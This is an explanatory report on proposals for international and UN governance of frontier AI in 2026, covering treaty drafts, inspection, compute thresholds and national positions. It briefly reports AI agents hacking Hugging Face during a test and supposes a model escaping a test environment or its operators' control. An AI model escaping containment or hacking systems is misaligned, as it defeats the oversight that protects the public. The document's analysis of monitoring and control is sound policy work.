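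Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing an AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries that could not carry these out alone would get help. He gave governments a year to develop the framework, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Membership would be "globally inclusive", according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

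This was a list of contents, with no draft text and no event that would trigger action. But Guterres suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted them to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. If a laboratory caught a model escaping from a test environment, for example, other laboratories could check their systems for the same weakness. None of this requires a new power, so the General Assembly could start the work by an ordinary vote.

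A year is very little time for the proposal. Governments needed eleven months to settle the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which have no binding powers. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the proposal or drop it. Growing political attention to AI works in its favour. At the Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But those leaders don't all have the same priorities. The Bridgetown summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share.

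Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. One such initiative had begun two months earlier, on 21 September, when Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published a statement (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also asked UN members to "explore" creating a body that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability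 thresholds are crossed".

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the Call at its launch. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of countries at 21 by the next day, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

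If governments created the institution as the Call describes it, they would first have to agree on thresholds, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Evaluators would test new models against these thresholds, and the institution would convene governments when a model crossed one. The Call describes no role for it beyond that, and nothing would oblige the developer to wait while governments talked. The Call also says the institution would "enable verification", which it could do by publishing methods and training other people's inspectors, whereas news coverage described a body that would "verify compliance".

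A capability threshold also causes a delay, because testers can only measure an ability once a model has it, and by then someone may have copied or stolen the model. Developers could shorten the delay by testing at intervals during training. Even a late meeting would be useful if the main worry were the next model, because governments would have evidence and a recent example to discuss. The modest wording probably also helped to attract signatories from five continents, few of whom would have agreed to inspections without knowing who would carry them out.

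Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulators and reviews their work, but its standards do not legally bind any government.

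### Two larger designs for the UN

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, convened a panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that reported in May 2025. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) defines AGI as systems that match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The panel's chair was Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a research network on the future. The panel's members included Yoshua Bengio, the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue.

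*AGI Governance and the United Nations*, by Glenn, describes the panel's proposal that the General Assembly hold a session on AGI and agree there on four further steps. An observatory would track research and give member states early warning. A certification system would check that an AGI system is secure, under control, not deceptive and aligned with human values. A framework convention would set shared objectives and leave the details to later protocols. Finally, a study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency. The panel proposed only a study of the agency because it considered managing AGI far more complex than the IAEA's work on nuclear systems.

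A framework convention lets states join before they know exactly what they will have to do. States moved quickly this way on the ozone layer, adopting a general convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting particular chemicals two years later. Progress on the climate was slower. The 1992 convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which took effect only in 2005. Glenn wants the whole programme finished in three years, so he is counting on something closer to the ozone timetable. But by 1987 chemical companies were already working on substitutes for the substances they had to give up, whereas AI developers have no substitute for more capable models.

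Certification is the weak point, because a certifier could not honestly vouch for a system's alignment without technical guarantees that Bengio says do not yet exist. It could still certify narrower things, such as whether a developer protects its model from theft and whether outside testers have examined the model. Those certificates would be useful as long as buyers and governments did not take them as proof of safety. The observatory depends least on unsolved science, and governments could set it up first. It would overlap with the Scientific Panel, which governments created a few months after the report came out.

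A second design comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the group that developed it, which included researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies, and academics from several countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes a platform with a General Assembly mandate, built on the UN's existing digital office and open to all UN members. The platform would coordinate UN agencies, set standards and have some authority over implementation. International conventions would gradually add binding duties.

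The platform would sort risks into tiers, and the Scientific Panel would help identify and classify them. Technical experts would handle routine risks, and specialised international organisations would handle those confined to one sector. A risk that might affect whole societies would go to senior officials and, if necessary, heads of government. In an extreme case, countries would follow agreed emergency procedures, such as suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of a model and freezing financial flows.

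These emergency measures go much further than anything in the Call, but the precedent cited for them is weak. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to the emergency committee under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on epidemics. That committee advises the agency's director-general, who can declare an emergency and issue recommendations that countries may ignore. The Assembly could create a similar committee for AI, but it cannot give that committee the power to halt experiments, because the Assembly does not have that power.

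The proposed conventions would bind only the states that joined. The group suggests regular public assessments that would damage the reputation of members that break the rules. The design would also change the Scientific Panel's job. Its reports must not prescribe policy, yet under the proposed tiers its rating of a risk could lead heads of government to meet. Governments would then have a strong reason to argue over the ratings.

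### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. The proposal relies on states putting pressure on each other by refusing to trade, which they can do without an order from the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper, as did José Jaime Villalobos, who later sat on the former presidents' panel.

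The process would start with minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Any state could apply for certification, and auditors would check whether it had suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries or whose supply chains rely on it. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making both bans a condition of certification, so that a country could not keep its certificate while trading freely with uncertified countries.

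Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. In 2015 it found serious failings in Thailand. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding new routes, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand replaced its regulator, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. Other governments, not ICAO, imposed the penalties. They trusted ICAO's finding and acted on it because unsafe planes would have landed at their airports.

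A ban on importing uncertified AI products would be hard to enforce. A customs officer inspecting a pump cannot tell whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model, and a company can reach a foreign model through an intermediary. The ban on chip exports would be easier to enforce, since so few firms make advanced chips. A harder problem is that few countries could do without AI products from the United States or China, whereas in aviation, Thailand needed access to Japan more than Japan needed Thai flights. The scheme would therefore put the most pressure on small and middle-sized states, unless one of the two big powers joined and restricted the other's access to its market.

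The idea has some political support. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. The European Union already imposes legal duties in its own market. Certification would add an outside auditor, so that each importing country would not have to judge every exporting country. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI, so the audit would not cover a military laboratory in a certified country.

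### Inspectors and non-proliferation

People who want "an IAEA for AI" want international inspectors to examine AI projects directly. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, sketches one version. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a developer deploys a model, and set security requirements for it. Individual countries would decide questions such as what a chatbot may say.

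The IAEA has fewer powers than the agency OpenAI proposed. A state signs a safeguards agreement and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors count the material, attach seals, install cameras and return to check for changes. An AI agency on this pattern would collect declarations of data centres and large training runs and compare them with what its inspectors found, but it would not license anyone. OpenAI's version could also limit deployment, a power the IAEA does not have over power stations.

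The Security Council veto would still shield the United States and China from punishment. An inspectorate could still be worth creating, because states could act on its findings themselves, as Japan did with ICAO's. A reliable report that a rival is keeping to the rules would also remove a reason to race. That benefit depends on whether the inspectors' verification methods would catch a violation.

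An "NPT for AI" would be a bargain between states, modelled on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which IAEA inspectors help to police. Under the NPT, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 kept their arsenals and promised to work towards disarmament. The others promised never to acquire such weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a comparable bargain led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI with states that joined, and keep the means of building dangerous systems from states that stayed out. A state that refused the bargain or broke it would lose access to chips.

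Many countries would dislike an arrangement that fixes who leads. India has always refused to join the NPT, calling it discriminatory, and an AI version would divide the world in the same way while the technology was still new. O'Keefe responds by proposing to share the gains, which could appeal to the many governments at Bridgetown that asked for computing power and have no prospect of training a frontier model.

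The bargain has a deeper flaw, however, when the risk is losing control of an AI system. The NPT could let five countries keep nuclear weapons because a bomb does nothing until someone launches it. A frontier model might act against its developer's intentions, and the first model capable of doing serious harm that way would most likely appear in a leading laboratory. Non-proliferation helps against misuse by keeping powerful models out of more hands, but it does not prevent an accident in a country that the treaty allows to continue development, unless the leading states also accept limits.

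### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, has drafted an agreement that would limit the leaders in AI first. MIRI's researchers have argued for two decades that an AI far more capable than people would probably escape human control. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025), would stop progress towards such systems until developers can build them safely, but would let people keep using existing AI.

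The United States and China would lead the starting coalition, and the ban would mean little without them. Other countries would then join. Members would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal, but developers would have to declare them and accept monitoring. Since leading models in 2026 took around 10^25 or 10^26 operations to train, every frontier developer would have to stop training at its current scale.

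Enforcing the limits requires knowing where the chips are. Members would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it into a facility that inspectors could monitor. The threshold is this low so that someone staying just below it could secretly train a small model but would need years to train one of the prohibited size. Sixteen chips performing 10^15 operations a second each would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. Real training runs get less than full speed out of their chips, so the true times would be longer.

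Better algorithms are the main threat to a fixed limit on computing power. If a new method cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of ten, a permitted run of just under 10^24 operations would achieve what used to take almost 10^25. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations shows that this is a practical concern. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances the most dangerous capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify. The thresholds could also come down. The research ban would close a gap, but governments would have to monitor what scientists study and publish, which is far more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to do well.

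Members would first use measures such as trade restrictions against a state that pursued forbidden development, and could escalate to sabotage and, at the extreme, military force. They could take the same measures against a state that had never joined. The agreement would thus back a written rule with the kind of threat that some strategists expect rival powers to make anyway.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not currently have the political will for any of this. They wrote the text so that it would be ready if leaders changed their minds, perhaps after a serious accident. The draft is also useful to people who reject its aim, because it specifies what a credible halt would require: registering chips, closing fields of research and possibly using force. Anyone who proposes a pause with fewer controls has to explain which of these they would do without.

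### Sharing the power to halt

The MIRI draft would initially depend on the United States and China. Under the MSADS proposal, many states would share the power to halt dangerous AI development. Any such plan must specify how many states have to agree to a halt. If one state can order a halt alone, it can use that power to hold back a rival, but if all must agree, the country running the project can block the halt.

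The number of states that must agree to halt a project greatly affects how often they make mistakes. Suppose twenty states share the power to halt a project, and each has a 5% chance of calling for a halt when the project is safe and a 60% chance when it is dangerous. If one call is enough, they will stop a safe project 64% of the time. If eleven must agree, they will almost never stop a safe project, but they will let a dangerous one continue about a quarter of the time. Requiring five calls makes both errors rare, with wrongful halts in about 0.3% of cases and hardly any missed dangers.

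Those figures assume that the states judge independently, but real governments don't. Allies share intelligence and tend to vote together, and a company that hides a test result deceives all twenty states. A middle threshold would still reduce the chance of one hostile government abusing the power. This threshold would help more if the states came from rival blocs and had separate sources of information.

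A vote to halt training would also need a physical means of enforcement. Most AI compute is in the United States and China, where local authorities control the buildings and the electricity. Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines, but that would slow the next data centre without interrupting a training run already under way. An immediate halt would require either the host government's compliance or chips with a built-in lock that several states could operate. The lock would have to be in place before the emergency, with the agreement of the countries whose chips it could switch off. States could threaten sabotage without such an agreement, but each would then have to judge the danger and act alone.

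At Bridgetown, Mottley described a smaller version of shared control. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. A buyer could negotiate this without a treaty. It would protect Barbados from a model in use there, but it would not stop the laboratory abroad from training the next one.

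### Uranium and chips

Most of the stronger proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, so their merit depends heavily on how similar the two technologies are. The best argument for the analogy is that their supply chains are alike. Uranium ore is common, but few countries can enrich it. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% in nature to about 90% for a typical weapon. Sand, the source of silicon, is also common, but very few companies can turn silicon into advanced AI chips. In both cases the difficult step needs specialised equipment that suppliers can refuse to sell. Uranium and AI chips also have civilian uses that states will not give up, so a complete ban on either would fail, and inspectors have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones.

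AI chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear materials. Many countries mine uranium, but one company makes almost all leading AI chips, and an agency could record each chip as it was made. Chips also wear out and become outdated within several years, so a hidden stock would steadily lose value, whereas plutonium-239, the other main nuclear weapons material, has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

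Inspectors can learn less from examining a chip than from examining a uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment leaves tiny particles on surfaces, and a laboratory can analyse a swab to find out how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a calculation leaves no such residue on the hardware. A data centre can also switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without any visible change to the building. An agency would therefore need to know what the chips were being used for as well as where they were.

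The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a loss of this much unirradiated material within a month. An AI agency could set a similar goal. To complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month, a cheater would need about 39,000 chips running at a full speed of 10^15 operations a second. That is about 2% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 3,900 chips.

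The kilogram figures have stayed useful for decades because physics does not change, but the chip figure would fall with every improvement in algorithms or hardware. Nuclear diplomacy also had more time. The first atomic bombs exploded in 1945, the IAEA began work in 1957 and the NPT took effect in 1970. At the doubling rate the Scientific Panel cited, the length of software tasks AI systems can complete would grow three- to eightfold in the year Guterres gave governments to write a framework. A treaty with fixed technical limits would be out of date before most parliaments had ratified it, so any serious design needs a quick way to revise those limits.

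The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails most clearly for software. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by checking the stock against the records, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the theft. The copy could fit on a few hard drives and would work as well as the original for anyone with enough chips to run it. An agency might therefore control who can train a frontier model and still have little control over who holds one afterwards. This is a reason to favour rules that apply before and during training, when a project still needs a large and fairly conspicuous data centre.

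Private ownership of AI companies need not be a major obstacle to international inspection. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention regularly visit privately owned chemical plants, and the IAEA inspects reactors that belong to commercial utilities. In each case the state gives the inspectors access and makes the company cooperate. AI companies have trade secrets to protect, but so do chemical companies. The larger difference is that a limit on frontier AI would hold back a commercial product, whereas governments built nuclear weapons for themselves and no ordinary business depended on having more of them. AI's customers and investors all over the world would lobby against the limit in every capital that had to ratify the treaty.

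## Who wants a stronger UN role, who opposes it, and on what grounds?

Support for UN oversight of AI is broadest among the governments of countries without frontier AI developers. The United States, whose companies lead the field, openly opposes it. China endorses a central UN role but has not opened its laboratories to international inspectors. AI companies have also asked for rules, mostly from their own governments.

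### The United States and China

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He promised to encourage AI rather than hold it back, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also said his government would watch the technology closely and try to keep the US lead safely. A year earlier his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies, and in February 2026 the US delegation voted against the members of the Scientific Panel. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety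 Coordination* (2026).

The United States has the most to lose from a limit on frontier AI, since nearly three quarters of recent AI compute is there. Under a UN treaty, governments with no comparable industry would help write rules that fell mostly on American companies. But the treaty would also give the United States a right to find out what Chinese laboratories are doing, which domestic law cannot provide. Trump's officials have sought that kind of reassurance in direct talks with China.

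China officially supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, a position set out in the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. The initiative also objects to exclusive groups and to barriers in the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American export controls on chips. The UN suits both aims because most of its members are developing countries that also want easier access to the technology. So far this support has committed China to very little, since neither the UN's scientific panel on AI nor its Global Dialogue on AI Governance can demand anything from a Chinese laboratory. A proposal for an inspectorate that could make such demands would better test China's support.

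China has also set up its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. WAICO is an independent body based in Shanghai, outside the UN system, although its members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. States normally ratify a treaty after signing it, so WAICO may not be operating yet.

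Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its declared aim is beneficial, safe and fair AI, and Xinhua's reports mention neither inspections nor limits on training. António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He may see it as a helpful partner, but it also gives China an alternative if it dislikes how UN talks go. Some governments are keeping both options open. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July and the Finnish and Norwegian Call two months later.

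### Europe, small states and the global South

European governments want to be able to check the foreign models that their citizens use. Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly that countries should learn to audit AI models themselves, so that they need not rely on "a handful of private actors". He also said every region should have its own computing power and language models, and that France intends to compete at the frontier. Joining a strict agreement would therefore limit France's own ambitions. The added burden would be smaller for the European Union as a whole, because developers selling there already have duties under the AI Act. A global rule would put similar duties on their competitors elsewhere.

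Barbados has no frontier developer, so a limit on training would do it almost no direct harm. The UN gives this country of under 300,000 people a vote in the Assembly equal to that of the United States. It could also warn Barbados about dangerous models and help assess them, work the country could hardly afford to do itself. Mia Mottley's wish for a "kill switch" as a condition of sale comes from the same weakness, since a small customer has little power to bargain with a large supplier. The main danger for such countries is that controls could make AI more expensive or harder to obtain.

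Much of the global South cares more about access to AI than about control of it. Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that a third of humanity is still offline, according to UN News' *Guterres*. He wants developing countries to have the tools to build systems with their own data and languages. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by a Geneva security-policy centre, describes India as mainly concerned with who can use frontier models and on what terms. President Lula of Brazil is more interested in the companies' power, and told the Assembly that a handful of them were running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI would deepen inequality without preparation, and offered to host a global AI hub for development banks,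 companies and researchers.

These aims can conflict with oversight of frontier development. Spreading chips and skills more widely would reduce the gap between countries, but it would also give inspectors more places to watch. A government that joins an agreement to obtain chips may lose interest if the agreement then restricts what it can do with them. The two goals could be compatible if countries received access to finished models, or enough computing power for local uses, in return for accepting monitoring of anything larger.

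The table compares what governments have asked for with the duties they have accepted.

| Government or group | What it supports | What it hopes to gain or fears losing | What binds it on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy and direct talks with China | Fears losing its lead | No international limit; some state laws require incident reports |
| China | UN-centred governance and WAICO | Wants influence and fewer barriers to chips; inspection would cost it secrecy | No international limit on training |
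| European Union | Human control, outside testing and common standards | Wants foreign developers to meet rules like its own | The AI Act, for models offered in its market |
| South Korea | Wider sharing of benefits | Hopes to become a centre for international AI work | A national AI law |
| Barbados | A framework negotiated through the UN | Wants protection and bargaining power | No international limit, and no frontier developer to which one would apply |
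| Other states of the global South | Access, skills and a voice in the rules | Fear dependence and exclusion | Varies; few have a frontier developer |

A government with no advanced AI developers to regulate gives up little by declaring support for a stronger UN role, but that doesn't make its support insincere. People in Barbados would suffer from a serious failure in a Californian or Chinese laboratory, and they have no vote in either place. However, even a hundred such governments cannot give an inspectorate the permission it needs to enter the data centres.

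### What companies and their staff have asked for

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. AI agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer during an OpenAI test, and the Scientific Panel had just warned that safeguards were "unravelling".

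All three requests could be met without an agency that has power over laboratories. In 2023, Altman and his co-authors went much further and outlined an international authority that could carry out inspections and limit deployment, though they did not say that the UN should run it.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies addressed the US government instead. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated 28 July 2026, they asked it to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They requested the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. Developing the tools first is sensible, because a government that cannot measure the pace of development at home or abroad has no way to agree on a slower one.

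In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside frontier laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan depends on national legislation, so by itself it would slow American laboratories but not Chinese ones.

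David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic, the company of the plan's author, can afford audits that would strain a new company, so the incentive exists. But the waiting period could also hurt Anthropic, because it would fall hardest on whichever laboratory had the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the few that might. Other opponents don't want to slow down. The head of Meta rejected calls for a slowdown in September, according to a headline in the Lithuanian newspaper Lrytas, and Trump's promise to "encourage" AI suggests that he opposes one too.

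Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, also looks to national law, but wants every country to act at once. Governments would license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. He would also halt recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever more capable AI. The plan needs no treaty, because a country can exclude a product without anyone's permission. But it would affect the laboratories only if enough large markets took part, and the largest market for American AI is the United States.

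### Is the UN the right forum?

Guterres bases his case for the UN on its broad membership. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said in Shanghai, arguing that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern a technology that will shape everyone's future. The moral argument is that people exposed to a risk should have some say over it. The practical argument is that a government that helped write a rule is more likely to enforce it on a company that builds a data centre on its territory. If the rules bound only the countries that now lead in AI, developers could move to a country that had never been consulted and felt no obligation to help.

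Most nations have no frontier AI to control, so an agreement of 191 states without the United States and China would leave most of the problem untouched. This objection to universal membership is strong today but may weaken with time. Better algorithms will bring frontier capabilities within reach of more countries, and an agreement between only those two would cover a shrinking share of the danger. Universal membership is more useful as insurance against that future than as a solution for 2026.

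The UN's membership also excludes Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading chips, and China would resist any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state. An agency that counted chips as they left the factory would need Taiwanese cooperation. A UN agency could probably get this through a contract with TSMC or an informal arrangement, but a body outside the UN would find it easier.

Critics also complain that the UN is slow. Diplomats prefer texts that every government can accept, and they took most of a year to agree on even the Panel and Dialogue, which have no enforcement powers. Assembly rules do not require consensus, however, and other governments outvoted the United States over the Panel's members. That worked because the decision imposed nothing on the losing side. A treaty with inspections would again be slow, because it would need signature and ratification by the states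 that an Assembly majority can outvote. Negotiations outside the UN would face some of the same delay, because inspection of secret laboratories is hard to agree on.

The veto is a more serious objection if the aim is enforcement, but the distribution of power would limit enforcement under any voting rule. The United States could refuse to join a coalition or walk out of a deal with China just as it can veto a resolution. No forum can force either country to stop training a model, short of a confrontation that everyone has reason to avoid. The veto adds a further problem because any of the five permanent members can use it to shield a friendly state from penalties. An agency founded by a separate treaty could partly avoid this by letting its members impose agreed trade measures themselves.

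The UN would also struggle to get the expertise it needs. It has no new money from governments for its AI work, and it is short of funds generally, partly because of cuts by the Trump administration, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The people who know how to test a frontier model mostly work for the developers or for a few national institutes, and a UN agency would find it hard to match industry pay. It could borrow specialists from those institutes, as international inspectorates have done before, but developers would suspect inspectors from rival countries of taking their secrets home.

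Supporters can fairly answer that the UN has done useful work with few resources. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics, a 2021 recommendation from UNESCO, its education and culture agency. UNESCO followed this with methods for governments to assess their readiness for AI. But this record is better evidence for a UN role in standards than in inspection, because examining a training run takes far more technical staff than writing principles and training officials.

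### A deal between two countries

The United States and China have moved faster on AI with each other than at the UN. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that when they met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Two years earlier Xi and Joe Biden had agreed only that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

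Bilateral talks need agreement between only two governments, which can discuss intelligence that neither would share with 193 delegations. They can also cover military systems, which the UN's Panel and Dialogue cannot address. The GCSP article argues for building on this kind of narrow common ground. It draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, which finds that the major powers worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. The group proposes that states test the most powerful models for these dangers before release, report serious incidents within about 72 hours, and leave everything else to national policy.

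Agreement on a list of dangers does not amount to agreement on limits. Keeping a model away from terrorists requires no sacrifice from either great power, because terrorists threaten both. But reducing the risk of losing control of AI may require the leading powers to hold back their own laboratories, and according to the article, this is the most debated of the four dangers. The proposed trigger is also weak, because it would apply only to models trained with about 10^26 to 10^27 operations or more, which would already miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. The group says that states should review the figure as algorithms improve, and the first review is already due.

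A deal between two leaders also depends heavily on the rest of their relationship. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that those curbs, an unfinished tariff agreement and political change in Washington could test the truce. Xi and Trump did agree to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan may give their officials something more durable to work with.

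Other countries would have no say in a bilateral deal and no right to check whether the parties were keeping it. They might reasonably suspect the two leading countries of dividing the market between them. But other countries could join the deal later. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments then negotiated changes and joined. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN Secretary-General, has herself said that the United States and China must agree on AI's future to protect humanity.

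### A coalition that opens later

A group of willing states could start sooner than the whole UN and be more representative than two governments. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian Call could form its core. Members with similar laws could recognise each other's tests, share incident reports and hire technical staff together, then admit any state that met the same standard.

The Financial Action Task Force grew in this way. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. Many had little choice, because banks are wary of customers in places the task force has blacklisted. An AI coalition would need comparable pressure, which could plausibly come from access to the European market or to the chipmaking machines that ASML produces in the Netherlands, a signatory of the Call.

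Without the United States and China, a coalition could cover at most about 18% of recent AI compute, on Epoch AI's figures. If the United States joined without China, coverage would be excellent, but China would probably see the group as an attempt to contain it. WAICO makes this danger more concrete, because it is also a small founding group that says it works for everyone. Two coalitions with different standards could each attract followers and then be very hard to merge. Latecomers would also have to accept rules they did not write, which is India's complaint about the NPT.

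On balance, a binding limit on frontier training would have to start with the United States and China, because nobody else can deliver it. The UN is better placed to supply shared evidence, common incident reports and a way for other states to join. A coalition is most useful for testing methods while the two leading countries remain unwilling. The main weakness of this arrangement is that its most important part depends on two governments that have so far agreed to a channel for talks and a principle about military decisions, but not to any limit on their laboratories.

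### Who will succeed Guterres?

As of 4 December 2026, nobody knew who would succeed Secretary-General Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the month. Under Article 97 of the Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so a candidate needs nine votes in the Council and no veto. Council members test support in secret straw polls, marking each candidate "encourage" or "discourage". They held their tenth poll on 30 November without finding a winner.

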